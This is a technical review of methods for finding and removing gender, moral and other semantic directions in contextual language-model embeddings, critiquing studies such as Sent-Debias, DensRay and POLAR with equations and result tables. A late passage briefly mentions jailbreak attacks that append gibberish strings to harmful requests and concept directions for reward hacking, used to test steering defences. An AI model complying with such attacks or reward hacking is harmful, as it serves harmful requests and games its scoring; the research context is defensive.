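The abstract of Basta and colleagues' study describes contextual embeddings as less biased than static ones, even debiased ones, but in their conclusion they say they could not determine whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce gender bias. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) repeated the abstract's claim in its review of earlier work, though it also warned that tests designed for static embeddings are not straightforward to apply to contextual ones. Basta's 2022 thesis shifts the emphasis, concluding that contextual embeddings of professions and stereotypical nouns strongly encode gender bias.

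The thesis also used LDA to try to separate grammatical from social gender in Spanish ELMo vectors, as Zhou and colleagues had done with static vectors. The resulting grammatical gender direction classified nouns with only 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 92% in the static vectors. Because this accuracy is so close to chance, the direction can't represent grammatical gender well, and subtracting it would not reliably remove the grammatical component from the gender direction.

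Other researchers used these methods on newer models. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) looked for gender directions in BERT, and *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) applied conceptors to BERT and GPT.

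## Gender directions in BERT, layer by layer

BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses attention in its layers instead of processing a sentence in two separate passes as ELMo does. Attention lets the vector for one word depend on the vectors for all the others, so swapping *she* for *he* can change every entry of every vector in the sentence, wherever the pronoun appears.

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Current language models are far larger, so the BERT results below are of historical interest, but researchers were still testing some of the methods in 2026.

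### Eleven pairs in two sentences

In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria looked for a separate gender direction at each layer. They took nine of the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used and added *queen*/*king* and *aunt*/*uncle*. They then wrote one sentence containing all eleven female words and some neutral ones, and made a second by replacing the female words with the male ones. They crowded the words together so that the context of each word would also be clearly female or male.

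After running both sentences through BERT, they subtracted the two vectors at each position, including those of neutral words, and ran PCA on the differences separately for each layer. At the input layer, before any attention, a neutral word has the same vector in both sentences, so the difference is zero. In later layers, its vector picks up information about gender from the surrounding words.

These zeros affect the centring. Suppose that $g$ of the $n$ positions hold gendered words, and let $m$ and $S$ be the mean and covariance of their differences. If the PCA software subtracts the overall mean, the covariance matrix at the input layer is

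$$\frac{g}{n}\left[S+\left(1-\frac{g}{n}\right)mm^\top\right]$$

If there are as many neutral words as gendered ones, half of $mm^\top$ remains after the subtraction, so the neutral words help preserve the shared gender shift. They help less in later layers if they move in the same direction as the gendered words.

### Separating female from male words

Bhardwaj and colleagues checked the directions by projecting other gendered words onto them. They used 222 pairs, such as *actress* and *actor*, to choose a threshold for each direction. Then they measured how accurately each threshold separated 404 female words, such as *ballerina*, from 595 male words, such as *baron*. Always answering "male" would be correct for 59.6% of these words.

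The first component had high accuracy at every layer. This is good evidence that the directions are related to gender, because nearly all the test words were absent from the two sentences. In the middle layers, the second component was about as accurate as the first.

The first component at each later layer also had a high cosine with the first component at the input layer. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly passes on the gender information in its input vectors and learns little more about gender in later layers. Henry found much lower cosines in newer models, so this stability is not general. Using the same words in the same sentence at every layer may also have raised the cosines, since whatever distinguishes *queen* from *king* at the input can persist.

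In the middle layers, the second component became more similar to the input layer's direction too. Bhardwaj and colleagues infer that it adds hardly any gender information, and that one direction per layer is enough. But the two components are perpendicular, so their cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the input direction must satisfy

$$c_1^2+c_2^2\le 1$$

If $c_2$ is 0.6, for example, $c_1$ can't exceed 0.8. The input layer's gender direction may be better read as split between the two components, in which case removing only the first would leave part of it.

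### Removing one direction per layer

Bhardwaj and colleagues' algorithm removes a direction before computing the next layer:

1. Run PCA on the differences at the input layer and keep the first component, $P_0$.
2. Subtract from every vector in both sentences its projection on $P_0$.
3. Feed the altered vectors into the next layer, and run PCA on the new differences to get $P_1$.
4. Continue in the same way up to layer 12, which gives 13 directions.

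To debias any other sentence, they remove the stored directions one by one as the sentence passes through the layers. Each layer therefore receives less gender information, much as in Dev and colleagues' more successful experiment on ELMo.

The directions found in this way had much lower cosines with $P_0$ than those found independently. This is partly because the procedure removes the component along $P_0$ from the vectors before a layer of BERT receives them. The layer adds to these vectors, so the component can return only through what it adds.

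Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested whether the removal made emotion predictions depend less on gender. They trained small neural networks on tweets to predict the intensity of an emotion from 0 to 1. The input was BERT's vector for a special marker at the start of the text, which serves as a summary. They ran the networks on template sentences that differed only in gender, such as one about *my mother* and one about *my father*, with 385 comparisons per emotion. The table shows how often each version scored higher when the networks used BERT's final layer. The last column is the correlation between predicted and correct intensities for real tweets.

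| Emotion | Female higher, before and after | Male higher, before and after | Correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92, 197 | 291, 177 | 0.666, 0.660 |
| Fear | 177, 175 | 204, 199 | 0.581, 0.593 |
| Sadness | 339, 243 | 44, 128 | 0.615, 0.604 |
| Anger | 18, 161 | 366, 212 | 0.627, 0.626 |

For anger, male versions scored on average about 0.030 higher than female versions before the removal and 0.003 higher afterwards. The predictions for tweets hardly changed, so the removal seems to have done little damage. A comparison with random directions, like the one Dev and colleagues made, would show how much of the improvement comes from removing gender in particular.

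The original gaps may not have reflected stereotypes in BERT. With vectors from layer 11 instead of layer 12, the joy network gave the female version the higher score 310 times and the male version 74 times, the reverse of the pattern in the table. The networks may have learned to use gender as an arbitrary cue. Removing that cue would help whether or not the gaps came from stereotypes.

As a further check, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained classifiers to tell female from male words. The classifiers were less accurate with the debiased vectors, and in the deeper layers they did worse than a simple classifier that didn't use BERT. The removed directions must therefore have contained much of the gender information the classifiers used.

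Bhardwaj and colleagues also applied the classifiers to neutral words such as *bidder* and *genius*. With the final layer's vectors, the classifier labelled 85.4% of them male before debiasing and 71.9% afterwards. They see this as evidence that BERT gives even neutral words a gender. The result could also come from English word forms. Many female words have an added ending, as in *actress*, while the male form has none, so *bidder* may look more like *actor* even without stereotyping.

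### What one sentence pair can show

Bhardwaj and colleagues set out to find a gender subspace that does not depend on context, but all their differences come from the same context. The earlier model of a difference vector then needs another term:

$$d_i=c+s+e_i$$

The new term $s$ is whatever is specific to this pair of sentences. Using more positions averages out the variations $e_i$ specific to each position, but $s$ is the same at every position, so it stays in the result along with the gender shift $c$. The positions also aren't independent, because attention mixes information from all eleven gendered words into every vector.

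A single sentence pair can still yield a useful direction, and this one did, as the results on the 999 test words show. Testing whether the direction depends on context would require repeating the procedure with other sentences. A sentence with eleven words for women or men is also unlike most text.

Bhardwaj and colleagues remark that using more gender pairs made it harder to find principal directions. This is surprising, because pooling more pairs should reduce noise. The extra pairs may have been less consistent, or a longer list may have made the sentence more unnatural. The result could also be an artefact if they judged the directions by explained variance. For unit differences with an average cosine of 0.5, the minimum share of variance explained by the first component falls from 67% with three pairs to 55% with eleven and 51% with fifty, even though the direction becomes more reliable.

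### Sent-Debias and the choice of mean

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, used thousands of natural sentences instead. Their method, Sent-Debias, looks for a gender subspace in the vectors of whole sentences:

1. Choose defining pairs. For gender they used the original ten from 2016, and for religion they used sets of three, such as *church*, *mosque* and *synagogue*.
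2. Find sentences that contain one of these words, and swap in its counterpart to make a second version of each.
3. Compute a vector for every sentence.
4. Centre the vectors, run PCA and keep the first $k$ components, $v_1,\dots,v_k$.
5. Replace each new sentence vector $h$ with $h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)v_j$.

The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken reviews in online videos. Liang, Li and colleagues left out the equalising step of hard debiasing because nobody can list all the sentence pairs that would need it. They also removed the subspace from every sentence, including those such as *she gave birth to me*, where gender is part of the meaning.

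The centring in step 4 is a problem. In the formula for the subspace, they subtract the mean of all female sentences from each female sentence and the mean of all male sentences from each male one. This makes both means zero, so the difference between them, $m$, disappears. If $A$ and $B$ are the covariance matrices of the female and male sentences, PCA then works on

$$C_{\text{class}}=\tfrac12(A+B)$$

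which describes only how sentences of the same gender differ from each other.

In an invented example, two female sentences have vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their male versions have vectors (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The first entry represents gender and the second represents topic. Subtracting the female mean (1, 0) and the male mean (−1, 0) leaves only second entries of ±3, so PCA returns the topic direction. Centring within each pair leaves only first entries of ±1, so PCA returns the gender direction. Centring by class therefore loses the main benefit of sentence swapping.

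Liang, Li and colleagues index the mean differently in their step-by-step listing of the algorithm, in a way that would fit within-pair centring. The formula may therefore contain a notation error, but implementing it as written could remove topic and leave gender in place.

The results come from the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts the words from WEAT into short templates such as *this is a …* and compares the sentence vectors. Over six gender tests, debiasing reduced BERT's average absolute effect size from 0.354 to 0.256. Estimating the subspace from simple templates gave 0.298. Averaging debiased word vectors to represent a sentence gave 0.861, much worse than unmodified BERT.

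The results were less consistent when BERT was fine-tuned first, meaning trained further for a particular task. Across three such tasks, nine of the 18 gender effect sizes moved closer to zero and nine moved further away. For ELMo, four of six moved closer, though none changed by more than 0.09. Debiasing reduced accuracy on a sentiment task from 92.7% to 89.1%.

Their evidence for using many sentences is better. Larger random subsets of 13,750 Wikipedia sentences gave lower average effect sizes for BERT fine-tuned on sentiment, and more consistent effect sizes for BERT fine-tuned on a question-answering task. Drawing the same number of sentences from more sources also helped. A subspace from a single sentence pair would probably be even less reliable.

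### DensRay uses every pair of words

DensRay needs two lists of words but no pairing between them. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, designed it for static embeddings. It looks for a direction along which words from different lists are far apart and words from the same list are close together. With $d_{vw}$ as the difference between the vectors of words $v$ and $w$, the objective is

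$$\max_{\|q\|=1}\;\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different lists}}(q\cdot d_{vw})^2-\alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same list}}(q\cdot d_{vw})^2$$

where $\alpha_{\neq}$ and $\alpha_{=}$ are weights. Since $(q\cdot d)^2=q^\top dd^\top q$, the objective equals $q^\top Mq$ for the matrix

$$M=\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different lists}}d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top-\alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same list}}d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top$$

The solution is the top eigenvector of $M$, so DensRay needs no step-by-step training. An earlier method, Densifier, used lengths instead of squared lengths and had to find its direction by gradient descent.

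This objective has a close connection to the mean difference. Over all combinations of a female and a male word, the average of $dd^\top$ is $A+B+mm^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are now the covariance matrices of the two lists. Over all combinations from the same list, it is $A+B$, provided that the lists are equally long. With equal weights, subtracting one from the other leaves

$$(A+B+mm^\top)-(A+B)=mm^\top$$

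whose top eigenvector is $m$ rescaled to length 1. DensRay then gives exactly the mean difference. In the example with gender and topic, the mean squares are 4 horizontally and 18 vertically between lists, and 0 and 18 within lists. The topic cancels, and only gender remains.

DensRay subtracts the variation within each list, so unlike PCA with within-pair centring, it does not depend on good pairs to cancel the topic. With lists of unequal length or unequal weights, the subtraction may be incomplete, and the result can differ from $m$.

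The direction that separates two averages isn't always the best for scoring words. When Dufter and Schütze used static embeddings to predict the sentiment or concreteness of new words, DensRay's average rank correlation with the correct scores was 0.581, within 0.001 of Densifier's. A linear support vector machine reached 0.618.

### Layers, heads and languages

Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, applied DensRay to BERT. They collected 5,000 occurrences of 46 gendered words from Wikipedia, half female and half male, and gave DensRay's two sums equal weight. Unless they rescaled the differences between embeddings, their gender direction at each layer was therefore the difference between the female and male means. They did not swap words within sentences, so the direction could also include differences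 in topic between sentences about women and those about men.

To test the directions, they gave BERT sentences such as *… is a professor* for 320 occupations, with the first word hidden, and compared the probabilities of *he* and *she*. They took the logarithm of the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller and averaged it over the occupations.

| Method | Average log ratio | Probability of *he* plus *she* | Perplexity |
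|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 1.98 | 0.85 | 3.77 |
| PCA on gendered words | 0.42 | 0.77 | 3.95 |
| Conceptors | 0.68 | 0.28 | 4.46 |
| DensRay | 0.36 | 0.86 | 3.81 |

A log ratio of 1.98 means one pronoun was typically about seven times as likely as the other. DensRay reduced this to 1.4 times. It hardly raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. No method was consistently best on WEAT and SEAT.

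Liang, Dufter and Schütze call the PCA method hard debiasing, but it uses the vectors of all the gendered words without pairing them. The table therefore doesn't compare DensRay with PCA on difference vectors. Scores on the occupation test can also improve either because the model's stereotypes are weaker or because it distinguishes gender less well. A model that couldn't distinguish *he* from *she* would score perfectly, though it would do badly on sentences where only one of them is correct.

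When they removed the gender direction from one layer at a time, the effect was strongest in layers 7 to 10. They also removed it from one attention head at a time. Each BERT layer has 12 of these heads, which carry information between words. The log ratio was between 1.0 and 1.4 whichever head they chose, and they concluded that no single head is responsible for gender. But all these values are well below the original 1.98, so either every head has a noticeable effect or the head experiments used a different baseline.

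Using more than one dimension did not reduce bias further and made BERT worse at predicting text. To save time, Liang, Dufter and Schütze computed every layer's gender direction in advance from the original model, though they acknowledged that removing gender from one layer changes the direction in the next. Bhardwaj and colleagues' algorithm avoids this mismatch by recomputing the direction after each removal.

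They also tested whether a direction found with English words works in Chinese, using a multilingual version of BERT. The average log ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.33 in English and from 1.39 to 1.22 in Chinese. In Chinese, one pronoun was still about 3.4 times as likely as the other, compared with 4.0 times before. The method also lowered the combined probability of the two pronouns from 0.31 to 0.17. The direction carries over between languages to some extent, but their conclusion that it effectively debiases Chinese is too strong.

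### Side-by-side tests

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared Sent-Debias with four other methods. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender and removes the directions the classifier uses. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on text with swapped gender words. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the model during further training. Self-Debias prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then makes the words favoured under that prompt less likely.

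As well as SEAT, they used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of stereotypes written by crowd workers. The score on each is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50% is ideal. These are the results for gender in BERT:

| Method | SEAT effect size | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.620 | 60.28% | 57.25% | 4.469 |
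| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.37% | 52.29% | 4.483 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25% | 51.15% | 6.152 |
| Self-Debias | not applicable | 59.34% | 52.29% | 5.494 |
| Data augmentation | 0.722 | 59.61% | 56.11% | 4.096 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66% | 55.34% | 4.202 |

Sent-Debias reduced all three measures with almost no increase in perplexity, although its effect on StereoSet was small. INLP reduced bias more but made BERT noticeably worse at predicting text. Liang, Li and colleagues measured a different SEAT score, 0.354, for the same version of the original BERT, probably because they used a different vector to represent each sentence. The difference between the two studies' scores is larger than the change Sent-Debias produced in either study.

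Sent-Debias did worse outside this setting. For race, it barely changed BERT's SEAT score (0.620 to 0.612) and slightly raised its StereoSet score. In GPT-2, an early text-generating model, it cut the gender score on StereoSet from 62.65% to 56.05%, the largest reduction of any method, but more than doubled perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect 50%, so a score closer to 50% may only mean that the model has become worse at predicting text.

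They judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall because it improved scores most consistently across gender, race and religion. They also warned against relying on these benchmarks alone. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, and none of the three tests can establish that a model is unbiased.

### Newer re-evaluations

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, repeated the comparison on seven models, from BERT to two versions of Llama with 3 billion parameters. They ranked the methods by their StereoSet and SEAT results, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so the scores don't measure how much bias remained. For gender, INLP averaged 0.67, Sent-Debias 0.60 and the original models 0.17. The best result, 0.88, came from combining INLP with GRADIEND, their own method for changing a model's weights. For race and religion, no method improved SEAT by a statistically significant amount.

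*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested Sent-Debias and INLP on BERT and on small models trained on little text. Sent-Debias reduced a combined measure of gender bias in every model, though its effect on performance varied. INLP also reduced gender bias, but when applied to race, it lowered accuracy without reducing bias.

*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies Sent-Debias to the last layer of a larger model, Aya Expanse, which is multilingual and has 8 billion parameters. But *BiasFreeBench* (2025) notes that researchers designed and tested projection methods mainly with benchmarks such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which measure the probability a model assigns to given words or sentences. A good score on these benchmarks does not establish that a chat model will give less biased answers.

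## Antonym pairs as axes for other properties

Word pairs can define directions for many properties besides gender. For example, subtracting the vector for *ugly* from the vector for *beautiful* gives a direction along which any other word can be placed. Researchers call such a direction a semantic axis. The idea predates word vectors. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues used a technique called the semantic differential, asking people to rate words on scales between opposites such as soft and hard. Three broad dimensions accounted for much of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

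Ratings of this kind can be used to check a semantic axis against human judgement. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on 32 scales. They built an axis for each scale by averaging the vector differences between the words in ten antonym pairs. In two Llama models, the words' projections on these axes correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from about 0.3 to just over 0.8. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, had earlier found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 using the fixed vectors that represent words before a language model's first layer.

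The axes overlap a good deal. When Kozlowski and Boutyline ran PCA on the 32 finished axes, the first three components explained over 45% of the variance in the smaller Llama model and over 33% in the larger one. If the axes were perpendicular and of equal length, three components would explain about 9%. Moving a word along one axis also changed how the model rated it on similar axes, so pushing *piano* towards *beautiful* could make the model more likely to call it *soft*. People's ratings overlap in much the same way, so the overlap isn't necessarily a mistake by the model, but it means that an axis for beauty also measures other things.

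### POLAR: antonyms as coordinates

In *The POLAR Framework*, Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) replaced all 300 coordinates of a static embedding, none of which has an obvious meaning, with each word's scores on 1,468 antonym pairs.

These scores are not projections. If $a_i$ is the difference vector of pair $i$ and $x$ is a word's original vector, POLAR looks for scores $p_i$ that rebuild the word from the axes:

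$$\sum_i p_i a_i = x$$

Suppose there are two axes, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and a word has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Its projections on the axes are 0.8 and 1, but its POLAR scores are 0 and 1 because the second axis alone reproduces the word's vector.

With more axes than dimensions, many sets of scores would work, and POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the axes span the whole space, this is

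$$p_i=a_i^\top M^{-1}x,\qquad M=\sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

Up to scale, $M$ is the matrix that PCA uses when the differences are not mean-centered. PCA finds the direction in which $M$ is largest, while POLAR divides by $M$, so a direction that many antonym pairs share counts for less. If most pairs partly contrast good with bad, for instance, POLAR gives that contrast less weight. Dividing by $M$ is also risky when the number of axes is close to the number of dimensions, because $M$ is then nearly zero in some directions. Mathew and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable in this case.

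Removing the overlap may also make the scores less like human ratings. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried a related correction, which evens out the spread of a model's word vectors in all directions, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They expected a fall because people's judgements overlap too.

### SensePOLAR: one axis for each sense

*Right* is the opposite of *left* in one sense and of *wrong* in another, so a single vector for *right* gives a poor axis for either. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by extending POLAR to contextual embeddings. It used 1,763 pairs of opposite senses, with example sentences for both, from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists each word's senses separately. It averaged the word's BERT vectors across a sense's example sentences to get a vector for that sense. It then subtracted the vectors of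 two opposite senses to get an axis, and changed the basis as in POLAR.

Replacing BERT's vectors with these scores did little harm to its performance. On two versions of a reading-comprehension test, F1 scores went from 93.15 to 93.12 and from 83.87 to 83.89. On a collection of nine language tasks, most scores fell by less than two points, though one fell by nearly five. The original vector has only 768 dimensions, so it can almost certainly be recovered from its scores on 1,763 axes. Random axes would preserve as much information, so these results don't show that the axes are meaningful.

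A survey by Engler and colleagues is more relevant. For a sample of common words, they mixed each word's five strongest-scoring axes with five random axes from the weaker half, and three people per word chose the five that fit best. The top-scoring axis was among their joint choices 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The top two axes were both chosen 56% of the time according to the results table (the text gives about 65%), compared with 22% by chance. Higher-scoring axes therefore tend to be more relevant, but choosing between strong and weak axes is a fairly easy test.

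Some scores are plainly wrong as descriptions. For example, *doctor* lies far towards *guilty* on the axis from *innocent* to *guilty*. Engler and colleagues suggest this is because guilty doctors get more news coverage than innocent ones.

### Axes from lists of adjectives

Much of the work on semantic axes aims to compare how different groups write about something. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) builds axes from BERT embeddings for this purpose and tests them in more detail than most such papers do.

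They represented each end of an axis, or pole, by a list of adjectives, because an axis between two single words depends too much on which words one picks. Taking a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding is a common way to make such a list, but the neighbours of *green*, in the sense of inexperienced, include *red*. They therefore took synonyms and similar words from WordNet, which gave 723 axes with an average of about ten adjectives per pole. For poles $P$ and $Q$, the axis is the difference between the averages:

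$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{w\in P} w-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{w\in Q} w$$

No adjective needs a particular partner, and the lists can have different lengths.

The choice of sentences matters because opposites often fit the same context. Both *beautiful* and *ugly* fit *she lived in a … house*, so BERT may give the two words similar vectors there. Lucy and colleagues collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective, hid the adjective and had BERT predict it. They discarded sentences where the antonyms were more probable on average than the synonyms, and kept the 100 remaining sentences where the synonyms were most probable. For comparison, they built axes from randomly chosen sentences.

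They tried both versions with and without standardising, which means subtracting each vector entry's average over many words and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction cancels out of the axis but changes the vectors of the words being scored. The division keeps a few entries with very large values from dominating the cosine.

To test an axis, the researchers left out one adjective at a time, rebuilt the axis from the others and checked whether the missing adjective was on the correct side. An axis counted as consistent if the missing adjectives were, on average, on the correct side for both poles. Three students also ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by how well the top-scoring poles matched 11 categories of occupation, such as science and sport.

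| Method | Average cosine of left-out adjectives | Consistent axes, out of 723 | Average rank by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 | 3.49 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 | 3.58 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 | 2.64 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 | 3.33 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 | 1.97 |

With random sentences and no standardising, BERT did worse than the older static vectors. Even the best method failed on 29% of the axes. *East* and *west* were hard to separate, as were *lower-class* and *upper-class*. Selecting sentences may also inflate the consistency score, because it picks contexts for the left-out adjective in which its synonyms fit well. The students' ranking doesn't have this problem, and it favours the same method.

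A high score can reflect any kind of association. For example, the top pole for health occupations was *unhealthy, pathologic, asthmatic*, which describes patients better than doctors.

Lucy and colleagues then applied the consistent axes to fourteen years of posts from mostly male online communities with extreme views about women and relationships. Words for women that became popular in the later years, when more hostile groups were growing, were closer to *detestable* and *dirty*. To separate the effect of the words from that of their context, the researchers replaced each word for a woman with *person* or *people* and scored the replacement. The replacements still scored closer to *detestable*, *sickening* and *dirty* than those in mainstream relationship forums, especially from late 2017 to mid-2019. The researchers point out that one can't tell from such scores whether a writer finds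 women unpleasant or is describing unpleasant things that happen to women.

### A moral direction without pairs

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a direction that separates things one should do from things one shouldn't. The idea was first proposed in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) and came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender subspace. Unlike *she*, which pairs with *he*, *steal* has no obvious counterpart, so Schramowski and colleagues ran PCA on the vectors of the actions without pairing or subtracting them.

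They chose verbs that an earlier method had rated as positive, such as *smile* and *congratulate*, or negative, such as *murder* and *lie*, and added neutral ones such as *go*. (The supplement lists 64 verbs, while the main text gives 54.) They put each verb into ten questions, such as *Should I …?*, and averaged the sentence vectors from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training to represent whole sentences. They treated the first principal component as the moral direction and used the projection of any new phrase onto it as the phrase's moral score.

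To check the scores, Schramowski and colleagues asked people yes-or-no questions about 117 actions, many with added context, such as *kill time* and *kill people*. The correlation between the moral scores and the share of people answering yes was 0.78 for 29 students in Germany and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online. The second and third components had almost no correlation with the answers. The direction also identified the more acceptable of two similar statements 84% of the time. When they used it to filter GPT-2's candidate next words, the probability of at least one toxic continuation after a toxic prompt fell from 0.71 to 0.31.

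The first component explained 25.64% of the variance, which is about a quarter and not the majority, as the paper describes it. A better comparison is with the first components of three sets of 64 random common verbs, which explained 14% to 15%. Those components correlated with the students' answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. Their shares of variance were nearly the same, so they did not distinguish the third direction, which had nothing to do with morality, from the other two.

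Even with the chosen verbs, the direction may represent pleasantness as much as morality. The positive verbs include *cuddle*, *cheer* and *relax*, and the negative ones include *slaughter* and *torture*. *Greeting my friend* scored 0.8 on this direction but *helping old people* only 0.1, although the people recruited online approved of both almost unanimously. *Eating meat* scored −0.6, while the same people gave it 0.8.

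In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) repeated the method in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. With sentence training, the correlations with the original human answers were between 0.74 and 0.86. Without it, most were close to zero, and English BERT's was −0.13. Schramowski and colleagues' claim that "BERT has a moral direction" therefore applies to BERT after this further training.

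Hämmerl and colleagues also found that the scores depend heavily on single words. *Traitors like you!* had a positive score in English, probably because of *like you*. The German *Pures Gift* (pure poison) scored 0.65 in a multilingual model, perhaps because *Gift* looks like the English word. Negation caused errors too. They had to reword some statements from a standard questionnaire on moral values to get coherent results, and no model's pattern of answers matched the average pattern in any country they compared. They also consider a single axis too simple to model morality, since it scores every sentence, even those with no moral content.

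### What pairing controls for

Suppose that the moral verbs did come in pairs, such as *lie* with *confess* and *steal* with *donate*. The covariance matrix of all the words would then split into two parts:

$$C_{\text{all}}=C_{\text{pair}}+C_{\text{mid}}$$

$C_{\text{pair}}$ is the covariance matrix after within-pair centring, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the covariance matrix of the pairs' midpoints. A pair's midpoint contains what its two words share. *Lie* and *confess* are both about speech, and *steal* and *donate* are both about property, so the contrast between speech and property is part of $C_{\text{mid}}$. Within-pair centring removes this contrast. Without it, PCA returns the moral contrast only if that is larger than the contrast between speech and property. Choosing extreme verbs makes the moral contrast large, which is probably why PCA on unpaired words worked for Schramowski and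 colleagues and failed with one of the random sets.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's also removes what all vectors share. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) uses the difference between one pair of antonyms for each axis because a component common to almost all words dominates the individual vectors. But subtraction can't remove an unwanted difference that all the pairs share, such as a difference in grammatical gender in Spanish.

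Researchers who use whole texts instead of single words can create the pairs they need. In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues published directions for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, such as honesty and reward hacking (exploiting a scoring system without doing the task). For each concept, they named an opposite and described the contrast in a sentence or two. A language model then invented a setting and wrote two stories in it, one for each side, with the same characters and similar plots. Two such models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each concept, in five languages and ten genres. This produced over two million stories for about $500. To get each direction, Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through another model, averaged its internal vectors for each side and subtracted one average from the other.

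The choice of opposite determines what the direction means. Most emotions other than *calm* are negative, so a direction from their average to *calm* mainly represents pleasant versus unpleasant. A direction from *anxious* to *calm* is more specific.

As with word pairs, changing which stories are matched would not change the mean difference. Matching helps by giving both sides the same mix of settings and characters. If the noise averages out over $N$ stories per side, two independently estimated directions should have a cosine of about $1/(1+r/N)$, where $r$ is the noise from one story per side relative to the signal. When Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two sides separately, the typical cosine was 0.39 to 0.47 with 8 stories and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. Both results fit an $r$ of about 9 to 12, which predicts a cosine of roughly 0.96 with 250 stories. When the stories stayed matched,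 the cosine with 250 per side was about 0.99, which fits an $r$ of about 3. Matching therefore seems to remove roughly three-quarters of the noise.

Directions computed from just eight stories separated new stories from the two sides fairly well. A randomly chosen story from the concept's side scored higher than one from the opposite side 81% to 93% of the time, even though the directions were still unstable. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a direction is accurate. The full directions also worked on stories from a language, genre or writing model that Scherbakov and colleagues had left out, with typical figures above 99%.

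Their evidence from real text is weaker. For every concept, a language model judged at least one of the highest-scoring passages from 128,000 web texts or 128,000 chats to be a genuine example. This doesn't measure how many examples the directions missed. Steering is a better test because it can be compared with steering along random directions. Some attacks add a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request to make a model comply. Under these attacks, steering Qwen3-8B away from the harmful concepts lowered the average harmfulness of its answers from 0.527 to 0.079, while random directions lowered it only to 0.377. In a Llama model, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions.

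The directions may partly represent vocabulary. They stabilized more slowly when the two sets of stories used more similar words. The directions for truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in all three model families. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high score can also come from a related concept.

### Why most of these methods use averages

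Of the methods above, only the moral direction uses PCA to find its direction.

| Method | Material for each direction | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Ten antonym pairs | Average of the differences |
| Mathew and colleagues (POLAR) | One antonym pair | One difference, then change of basis |
| Engler and colleagues (SensePOLAR) | Example sentences for two opposite senses | Difference between averages, then change of basis |
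| Lucy and colleagues | Two lists of adjectives | Difference between averages |
| Schramowski and colleagues | 64 unpaired verbs | PCA on the verbs' vectors |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | 1,000 stories per side | Difference between averages |

With few pairs, PCA adds little to averaging the differences. For a single pair, within-pair centring followed by PCA returns the difference vector. For two differences of length 1 that are less than 90 degrees apart, the first component points in the same direction as their average. With ten pairs the results can diverge, but ten vectors in several thousand dimensions are too few to estimate well how the differences vary, and a few unusually long or similar ones can determine the component. An average also has the correct sign, and it works with unpaired lists like those of Lucy and colleagues.

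Scherbakov and colleagues had enough stories for PCA but chose the mean difference. They cite theoretical guarantees for it and earlier results in which it did better than sparse autoencoders, which learn large numbers of directions from unlabelled data.

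## Removing or swapping a gender direction in GPT-2

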